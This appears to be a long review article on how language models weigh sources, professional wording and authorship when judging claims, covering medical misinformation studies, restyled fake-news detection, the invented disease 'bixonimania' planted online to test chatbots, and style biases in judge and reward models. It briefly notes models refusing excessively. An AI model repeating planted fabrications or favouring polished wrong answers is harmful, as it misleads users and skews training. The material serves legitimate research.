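Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. They also consider that developers may have trained the models to be cautious about sensitive subjects. In either case, the label affects the judgment for a bad reason, because whether a view is unusual for its author has no bearing on whether it is right. If anything, a person who contradicts their government's position is less likely to be speaking out of loyalty, which might be a reason to take the statement more seriously. These examples are among the most extreme in the study, however, and the average effect for most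 topics was far smaller.

### Stated and observed preferences

Both experiments with named publishers tested whether developers can learn a model's source preferences by asking it, and the answers were unreliable.

Khan and colleagues first asked each model to rank two sources by name, then had it choose between articles or products from those sources. They compared every source with every other and recorded the percentage of comparisons that each source won. The table gives the standard deviation of these percentages. It is zero if a model treats all sources alike, and between 29 and 30 if it always follows one fixed ranking.

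| Model | News, names only | News, with articles | Shops, names only | Shops, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

When asked about news outlets by name, all five models followed an almost perfectly fixed ranking. The ranking had less influence when the models compared articles, which is reasonable because the articles gave them something else to judge. Ministral-8B also ranked the shops very consistently by name, but the shop made almost no difference when it chose between two products with the same name, price and description. The same explanation does not work here, because the products did not differ in anything else the model could judge.

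A preference can reverse too. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news outlets with fewer followers on X when the question was only about follower counts, but favoured outlets with more followers when it was choosing between articles. Models also often responded differently when a source's age was given as a founding year ("established in") rather than as the equivalent number of years.

Schuster and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented sources. For 195 combinations of model and pair of source types, they compared the preference the model stated when asked with the one it showed when choosing between conflicting facts. In 139 cases the stated preference went in the same direction as the observed one and was significantly stronger. In 38 it went significantly in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B named older people as more credible but favoured younger people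 when choosing between facts. A company that wants to know which sources its chatbot will favour therefore has to test it on conflicting documents and swap the source names between them.

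## False claims in professional wording

A text can suggest a trustworthy source without naming one. Hospital notes, news reports and journal abstracts each have a recognisable style, and a model that has learned to infer who wrote a text from its style may be more likely to accept a false claim written the way a doctor or reporter would write it. The study that altered patient messages showed that style can change a model's medical advice, but it did not test whether style makes a model more likely to accept a false claim.

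### Discharge notes and Reddit myths

*Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, February 2026) tested language models on false medical claims in three kinds of text. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, these were real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added to each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

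When the prompt simply asked for errors, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives 46% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit myths. The overall figure depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers used, so the separate figures are more informative. (Mount Sinai mentions nine models and over a million prompts, while press reports on the paper count 20 models and mostly 3.4 million prompts.)

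GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the highest rate for any model was 63.6%, according to The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*. Models with extra training on medical text often did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

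Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that for these models, the wording of a claim matters more than its accuracy. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* has since named this mechanism "clinical language shielding" and cites the study as documenting it.

The gap between 46% and 9% doesn't establish this, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Physicians invented the recommendations in the notes, so no website had discussed them in that form. The Reddit myths were already circulating, and a model may have read many pages that refute them. Henry Miller, writing in Science-Based Medicine, says the 9% was for "the same false claims" in a casual style, but Mount Sinai's description of the three collections contradicts him.

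To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to put a Reddit myth in a discharge note and the cold-milk advice in a Reddit post. The table shows two invented sets of results for such a test.

| What matters most | Milk advice in a note | Milk advice on Reddit | Myth in a note | Myth on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 46% | 41% | 14% | 9% |
| The format | 46% | 14% | 41% | 9% |

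Moving a claim from Reddit to a note adds only 5 points in the top row but 32 in the bottom row. The study measured only the equivalent of the first and last columns, whose values are the same in both rows.

The models accepted few of the false claims in the physician-written scenarios, so professional authorship alone was usually not enough to make them accept a false claim. This is some evidence against Klang's interpretation, but it isn't decisive, because the scenarios were short and may have sounded less official than a hospital record.

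The study also had no control for a general tendency to reject claims. All of its prompts contained misinformation, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes, so a model that called everything false would have had a perfect score. When the researchers asked whether a plain prompt contained a logical fallacy, the rate of false alarms reached 62%. Some of the low acceptance of misinformation in Reddit posts could therefore come from models rejecting forum posts whether or not they are true. Including correct advice in both formats would have tested this.

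Such a habit would be partly reasonable, since discharge notes are usually more reliable than forum posts. But the models' task was to look for errors, and a model that can identify why the milk advice is wrong should reject it in both.

### A senior clinician's endorsement

The researchers did hold the claim constant in one part of the design, where they presented each case with a plain prompt and with prompts built around ten logical fallacies. In the plain prompt, they asked the model whether a recommendation contained any medically incorrect information. In the appeal to authority, they wrote that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation, or wrote as a user claiming to be that clinician, and then asked whether the model considered the recommendation medically correct.

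| Prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain | 32% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| Many people support the claim | about 12% |

The clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by 3 points. Miller calls the effect of the two harmful framings dramatic in one paragraph and very slight in another, and the second description is accurate. The appeal to popularity had a much larger effect, but it made the models more sceptical, perhaps because they had learned that people often say "everyone agrees" when an argument is weak. Most of the other framings also lowered acceptance or left it about the same.

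Even the 3 points are hard to attribute to authority, because the question changed as well. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would report an error under the plain prompt and approve the claim under the other prompt. If all ten framings ended with the same question, comparing the clinician's endorsement at 35% with the crowd's at 12% would be better. Giving the clinician more weight than the crowd is sensible.

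These prompts also changed only the text around the claim. They show how models respond when someone vouches for a recommendation, so they are closer to the experiments on source names than to a test of professional wording.

A smaller study tentatively supports Klang's view. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined how a model judges shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos. It suggests that institutional and technical terms may make models more likely to accept misleading videos as real. But the study covered only 74 videos, which a single author labelled, and it did not fully examine what the terms meant in context.

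### News stories in another publisher's style

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how 13 fake news detectors perform when an article's style changes but its story stays the same. They used three collections of labelled articles, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact and LUN contain mostly political stories, and GossipCop contains celebrity news. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and the fake ones in the style of CNN. They then compared the detectors' performance on the original and rewritten articles.

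They measured performance with F1. For one label, such as "fake", this combines precision P (the share of articles with that verdict that deserve it) and recall R (the share of articles deserving the verdict that receive it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The reported score is the average of the F1 for "real" and the F1 for "fake". On a balanced set, guessing at random gives about 50%. Calling every article "real" gives an F1 of 67% for "real" and 0% for "fake", an average of 33%.

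| Detector | PolitiFact, original → restyled | GossipCop, original → restyled | LUN, original → restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 63% → 33% | 54% → 26% | 71% → 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% → 42% | 56% → 40% | 80% → 60% |
| RoBERTa | 87% → 76% | 74% → 71% | 82% → 52% |
| SheepDog | 88% → 81% | 76% → 74% | 93% → 86% |

LLaMA2-13B and GPT-3.5 received only an instruction. RoBERTa is a smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled articles, and SheepDog is their own detector. The "38%" in the paper's summary is the largest drop, from 71% to 33%, which is 38 percentage points, or more than half of the original score.

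LLaMA2-13B scored 26% on GossipCop. On a balanced set, a score below 33% means that the detector got more than half of the articles wrong, so the rewriting misled the model as well as removing a useful clue. Compared with the medical study, this is much stronger evidence that wording can outweigh content, at least in models from 2022 and 2023.

Since the researchers changed the real and the fake articles together, the main scores don't show which change lowered them. A further test strongly suggests that much of the drop came from putting true stories in tabloid style. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the real PolitiFact stories in the style of *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer*, LLaMA2-13B's score rose from 33% to 54%, which recovered about two thirds of the 30-point drop. Using *The New York Times* instead of CNN for the fake stories raised it only to 34%. The switch to *The Sun* raised the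 score by 11 and 18 points on the other two collections.

The rewriting may have changed the substance as well as the style. GPT-3.5 was instructed only to rewrite the article in the publisher's style, and an imitation of the *National Enquirer* may exaggerate or add lurid details. A detector that marks such a story down may be responding partly to new falsehoods. Wu and colleagues report that language models generally preserved the content when they changed an article's tone, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The main comparison also lacks a control like the "Thanks for reading!" edit, such as a rewrite that keeps the original style, so some of the drop could come from machine paraphrasing itself.

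Style was a useful cue in the original collections because the hoaxes and propaganda in them read differently from mainstream reporting. But anyone can now change an article's style by giving a language model a one-sentence instruction.

The SheepDog detector is trained to ignore style. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a reliable tone, such as "objective and professional", and once in an unreliable tone, such as "sensational". Training then reduces the sum of three penalties: one for giving the rewrites different verdicts from the original, one for giving the original the wrong verdict, and one for mispredicting which content-based faults the article has, such as a lack of credible sources.

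Nearly all of the benefit on LUN came from the rewritten articles. Without them, SheepDog scored 53% on the restyled test, about the same as RoBERTa's 52%. Without the list of faults, it still scored 85%. In Sadrieh's experiments, penalising a model for answering rewordings differently did not reliably help on new material. SheepDog's success may depend on its narrower task, since it had to ignore only one kind of variation and the variation in the test was very similar to that in training.

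### Celebrity gossip and hard news

Some newer models may be biased against entertainment news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models whether true articles from GossipCop were real or fake. The articles included 1,421 entertainment gossip stories and 379 hard news stories on subjects such as politics and crime. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the genres.

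The main comparison used only true stories, so it doesn't show whether Claude and Gemini judge news better or just label nearly everything real. DeepSeek tended to label true gossip stories as fake, yet it identified only 51% of the 347 fake entertainment stories in a separate test.

To test whether style caused the errors, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true entertainment stories as hard news. If the breathless prose alone were responsible, the errors should have fallen. DeepSeek called five stories fake before the rewrite and five afterwards, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16, as it corrected two and made seven new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so it is unclear whether the rewriting made GPT-5.2 worse.

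The models' answers were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original prompt on DeepSeek's 249 false alarms, 94 verdicts changed to "real", even with random sampling turned off. At that rate, about two of the five stories in the rewriting test would have changed to "real" without any edit. Fifty articles are too few to detect a modest effect of style when verdicts vary this much between runs.

Lai also read the models' explanations for 85 errors. In 34% of them, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In 25% it seemed to treat entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of source, and another 7% showed both patterns. The first objection is often fair, since a model without a search tool can't check whether two people are dating. But the model had to answer "real" or "fake", and a story that can't be verified may still be true. Such doubts would fit better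 in the credibility score that Lai also requested.

Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 errors and did not measurably reduce the number of fake stories it caught. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

These results don't contradict the earlier experiment. Lai rewrote true gossip to look more respectable, whereas Wu and colleagues made true stories look like tabloid gossip and false ones look respectable. The models they tested are also several years apart. Newer models may be less sensitive to style, but testing that would require the full set of changes, including rewrites of false stories.

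### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long in front of screens. She wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention on the internet into a full-blown disease, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the story in Nature in April 2026.

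A careful reader would have seen that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, has the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design" in its title.

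Chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of their answers from Nature's report. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched. La Nación (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, said the disease might affect one person in 90,000.

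The answers depended on how people asked. Some questions named the disease, which implied that it existed. When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled out the more likely causes and said that she spent a lot of time in front of screens. This is less alarming than a confident diagnosis at the start, but the chatbot still suggested a disease that does not exist.

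People made the same mistake in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to aicentral's *Bixonimania*, the journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted it. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content", nearly two years after posting it.

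### How the disease reached the chatbots

The team planted the name "bixonimania" on public websites, and chatbots later repeated it. When a user lists only symptoms and a chatbot answers with that name, it must have come from the planted texts or from something that repeated them. Nobody has established whether the chatbots learned it in training or found it through a web search.

Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training, pointing to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. She says she was surprised that no filter had kept the preprints out. aicentral states as fact that training pipelines took in the papers, but offers no evidence.

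The dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from web search. The first blog posts appeared in March 2024, and Copilot and Gemini were describing the disease in April. Developers usually collect training text months before they release a model, so a few weeks would have been an extremely short time for the posts to reach the models through training. Copilot was also part of the Bing search engine, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. Later answers could have come from search, training or both. Testing the same models with web search turned off would help to separate the two.

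Some of the answers may not have come from judging a text at all. A model can make up a description for an unfamiliar name in a question, and "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" would suit almost any invented disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* citation made models treat bixonimania as more credible. That is possible, but the chatbots were already repeating the claim in April 2024, and she gives no comparison of their answers before and after the citation.

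How much the scholarly style contributed is also uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university and a researcher, expecting them to make the claim look credible, but she says the models picked up the blog posts as well. The team did not plant a second disease in casual posts alone, so there is nothing to compare the preprints with. As with the hot-dog post, almost no other pages matched a question about the subject.

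We also don't know whether any chatbot read the admission that the paper was made up. The search software may have given the model only a serious-sounding passage about eyelids and blue light. In that case, the model lacked the decisive evidence, and the fix would be to show it more of the document. If the model had the whole paper in its context and still presented the disease as real, it failed to use a plain statement that any reader would understand.

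## Models grading answers: length, formatting and authorship

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers because paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive. They then train new models on the grades. If a grader favours long answers with headings and bullet points, a model trained on its grades will tend to write such answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

### From ratings to a trained model

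A judge model is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how the popular benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto uses one. For each of 500 questions, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 verdicts.

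Preference training uses similar comparisons to change a model. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the difference between two scores determines a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer), averaged over all the pairs. For a single pair, this penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The developer then has the main model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model to make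 high-scoring answers more likely.

The penalty depends on which answer the raters chose, not on their reasons. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.4 points higher, because a 0.4-point lead corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. The main model can then gain those points on every question by writing more. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency to write long answers, unless something else in the training counteracts it. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the raters' choices, but those choices contain the same preference.

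*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real reward model. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. By the formula above, the longer wrong answer would beat the correct one about 54% of the time.

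### Separating style from quality in Chatbot Arena

The best-known human ratings of chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which estimates how the chatbots would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. It adds four terms to the difference in scores:

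log-odds that A beats B = (β(A) − β(B)) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β is a chatbot's score, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, lists or bold text. The weights γ come from the votes. Each difference is divided by the total, (a − b) / (a + b), so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the weights are comparable.

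An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Chatbots A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and B usually writes more.

| Battles | Number | Won by B | Odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 1.50 |
| A's answer is longer | 200 | 60 | 0.43 |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 1.17 |

Without a correction, B ranks first with 54% of the votes. The correction adds one term for length, which multiplies B's odds by some factor when B writes more and divides them by the same factor when A does. Equal-length odds of 0.80 and a factor of 1.87 fit both rows, since 0.80 × 1.87 = 1.50 and 0.80 / 1.87 = 0.43. B would therefore win about 44% of the time at equal length, so A ranks first. The correction relies on the 200 battles where A wrote more. If B had always written the longer answer, we could not tell from the votes between these two chatbots whether B won through length or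 quality.

In the real votes, length had a weight of 0.249, far above the weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. The correction changed some ranks considerably. (Several chatbots can share a rank.)

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
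|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus swapped order in the ranking, and both moved further when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone than for length alone. The formatting weights are small when the model includes length, but long answers also tend to contain more lists, and the weight for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 without the length term. The combined effect of length and formatting is therefore more certain than the share due to each.

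Style was only part of the reason for GPT-4o-mini's high rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and mentions Claude's excessive refusals as well as GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. Style control does not adjust for refusals, and arguably shouldn't, because an unnecessary refusal is a real fault.

LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better, and the correction cannot separate that improvement from voters' preference for length. The corrected ranking may therefore place a chatbot lower than it deserves. A randomised trial, where voters see long and short versions of the same answer, would provide better evidence, and LMSYS said it hoped to run one.

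LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extends the analysis to tone and has the same problem. It used a model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.03 after controlling for length, formatting and the chatbots' own strength. Emojis had almost no effect. Tone is also mixed up with correctness. In LMArena's example of a negative answer, the chatbot corrects the user's wording and then gets a simple puzzle about sisters wrong. Voters who rejected that answer may have been reacting to the mistake.

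Developers can tune a chatbot to these preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place. It fell to fifth under style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) observes that a company's best score tends to rise with the number of models it releases. More entries give a company more chances to learn what voters like, though companies with the resources to enter many models may also have better ones.

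The preference for style does not seem to have faded quickly. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style weights were fairly stable over time. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for loading time.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 12 May 2026 reports two other biases in a new kind of battle that begins partway through an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry model. The preference for the same company is not necessarily a mistake, since an answer that fits the rest of the conversation may be more useful, but it is unfair to a model that takes over from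 a competitor's.

### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

Liu and colleagues built a test in which they controlled both the correctness and the style of the answers, whereas Arena's analysts had to work with whatever the chatbots wrote. They collected about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. For general knowledge, GPT-4o wrote both answers, with deliberate factual errors in the bad one, and people checked the result. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered repeatedly until it produced one right and one wrong solution.

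GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and other formatting. This gives nine pairings of a good answer with a bad one. The good answer has the more elaborate style in three pairings, the same style in three, and the less elaborate style in three. A reward model that considered only style would score 100%, 50% and 0% on these groups, while one that considered only substance would score the same on all three.

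| Reward model | Good answer more elaborate | Same style | Bad answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, at 70.1%, but it scored 46.6%, slightly below chance, when the bad answer was more polished. The paper's summary presents 46.6% as what the best models can achieve on these pairings, but SOLAR reached 69.4%. Unlike Skywork's model, SOLAR did better when the bad answer was more polished than when the good answer was, which suggests a mild preference for plain answers. A high score on pairings where the bad answer is more polished therefore does not, on its own, show that a model ignores style.

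The results were worst for mathematics and programming. When the wrong solution was more elaborate, Skywork's model identified the correct one in only 28.4% of mathematics pairs and 30.7% of programming pairs. Across all nine pairings, its accuracy in these areas was 60.6% and 54.5%, not much better than guessing. It apparently could not distinguish most correct solutions from wrong ones, so little offset its bias towards longer ones. Its accuracy was 95.7% in safety, where the difference is obvious because one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other fulfils it.

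For general knowledge, the design is a somewhat unfair test of the reward models, because the good summaries averaged 40 tokens and the formatted bad answers averaged 489. Someone who wanted a full explanation might reasonably prefer a long answer with one error to a single correct sentence. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where even the short solutions averaged 319 tokens and a solution with the wrong result has failed.

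These figures describe the reward models of 2024, most of which converted an answer directly into a score. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict and can redo a calculation in the process, so current judges may not do as badly on mathematics.

### The cost of an error and the cost of sarcasm

To find out what judge models reward when they compare whole chatbots, Feuer and colleagues asked them for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five qualities. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

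The striking figure for style does not prove that style determined the verdict. The judge gave all its scores in the same reply, so it may have given higher style scores to answers it already preferred for other reasons. The correlations also compare whole chatbots' scores, and a chatbot that is better in one respect is often better in others.

Changing the answers is a more direct test. The researchers took all the answers from their highest-scoring chatbot and made one type of change at a time. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, such as turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim. It also acted as the judge, to save money.

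| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score. If the chatbot had originally won half its comparisons, it would still win about 44% with a factual error in every answer, but only 2% with sarcasm.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges forgive major errors and punish unconventional style. The ordering is worrying, but the changes differed in size. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the error affected one fact in a long answer that may otherwise have been better than the baseline's. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may have missed many of the errors. If so, the 13% reflects a lack of knowledge more than a low weight on accuracy. Varying the number of errors, and separately asking the judge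 to find them, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The paper also compared how different benchmarks rank eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. So Arena-Hard-Auto's judge model reproduced voters' preferences fairly well, probably including their taste for style. Voters aren't wrong to want clarity and tact, which a test of facts doesn't measure, but a high score from a judge model is poor evidence that a chatbot is more accurate.

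### Human and machine authorship

If judge models learned their preferences from text and ratings, they might also favour writing by other models. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this and, separately, the effect of telling a judge who wrote a text. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a plain account of the incident and a short instruction. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

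Some participants saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so GPT-4's text appears as human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models showed no preference for machine-written text, while people slightly preferred it. This is evidence against a general bias among models towards machine-written text. It doesn't rule out such a bias in ordinary prose, because a model imitating Cockney can use little of its usual style.

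The labels had a much larger effect. Haverals and Martin measure it as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. This is the effect of swapping the two labels, so it is larger than the effect of adding correct ones. With correct labels, models chose GPT-4's passage about 20 points less often than with no labels.

The original labels named GPT-4 and Queneau. Queneau invented these exercises, so his name on a passage is some evidence that it follows the style as he intended. His fame could also have influenced the judges. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect was about the same size each time, so Queneau's reputation cannot explain most of it.

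A second experiment replaced GPT-4 as the writer with 14 models, which also served as the judges. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points on average, so the bias does not depend on one model's writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned it from human prejudice against machine art, partly through preference training, but they did not test that explanation.

A shift of this size is hard to defend, because the judges only had to say which passage matched a style, and they could read both passages. Authorship might matter to someone who wants to know whether a poem expresses a real experience. Without labels, the models had judged the two sets about equally good. The word "AI" had a strong effect compared with an author's nationality, which made little difference for most topics in Germani and Spitale's experiment.

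### When style is part of the merit

A judge of literature should respond to style, because style is much of what a novel offers. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) tested what DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rewards in literary prose. The model gave marks out of 10 to five well-known passages, by writers including Virginia Woolf and George Orwell, and to versions that Moëll had weakened. Moëll repeated the experiment five times.

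Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, and the drop varied by about as much between runs. Simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 points, making the voice generic by 2.3, and all the changes together by 5.6. The effect of voice depended heavily on the author, with a drop of 5.7 points for Woolf but only 0.4 for Orwell, whose prose is much plainer. Results were broadly similar for a second reasoning model, QwQ.

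A simple preference for impressive words does not seem to explain these results. In a related test of 30 texts, ranging from work by Nobel Prize winners to anonymous forum posts, news reports had the most difficult prose by a standard readability formula but received lower marks than the literary passages. DeepSeek R1's explanations were also an unreliable guide to its marks. It often praised a passage's vocabulary in its reasoning, but simplifying the vocabulary hardly changed the marks.

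Fame could account for some of the scores. In the test of 30 texts, the model named the author or work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages. Those four averaged 9.5, while the fifth, by James Baldwin, received 8. Heavy editing can make a famous passage both worse and harder to recognise, so a lower mark might partly reflect the model's failure to recognise it. Moëll also wrote new passages in the style of five authors. These averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but Moëll points out that the imitations really were worse. Weakening unpublished work by good writers would avoid the problem of recognition.

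The experiment used only five weakened passages, so the exact losses mean little. It does show why a correction that removes every effect of style would be wrong for some tasks. Sensitivity to voice helps a judge distinguish Woolf from a bland paraphrase, but it is a fault when the judge is grading a proof.

### Correcting a judge model

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, is an easy way to correct for position bias. But it has no effect on a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in either order.

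Style control accounts for length, and developers can apply the same regression to a judge model's verdicts as to human votes. The method suits leaderboards, which have thousands of comparisons for estimating the weights. It is less useful for a single verdict, because the average effect of length is little help in judging whether the extra paragraphs in one answer were needed.

A rubric makes the criteria explicit by listing qualities to score separately, but the results so far are mixed. Feuer and colleagues gave their judges five criteria, and the overall score still followed style almost perfectly. Nemotron-340B-Reward, one of the reward models in the table above, scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones in safety, but that the scores for good and bad answers overlapped heavily in mathematics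 and programming. Scoring correctness separately doesn't help a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Rubrics may do better if the judge can check each item, such as whether a program handles an empty list, but neither experiment tested that.

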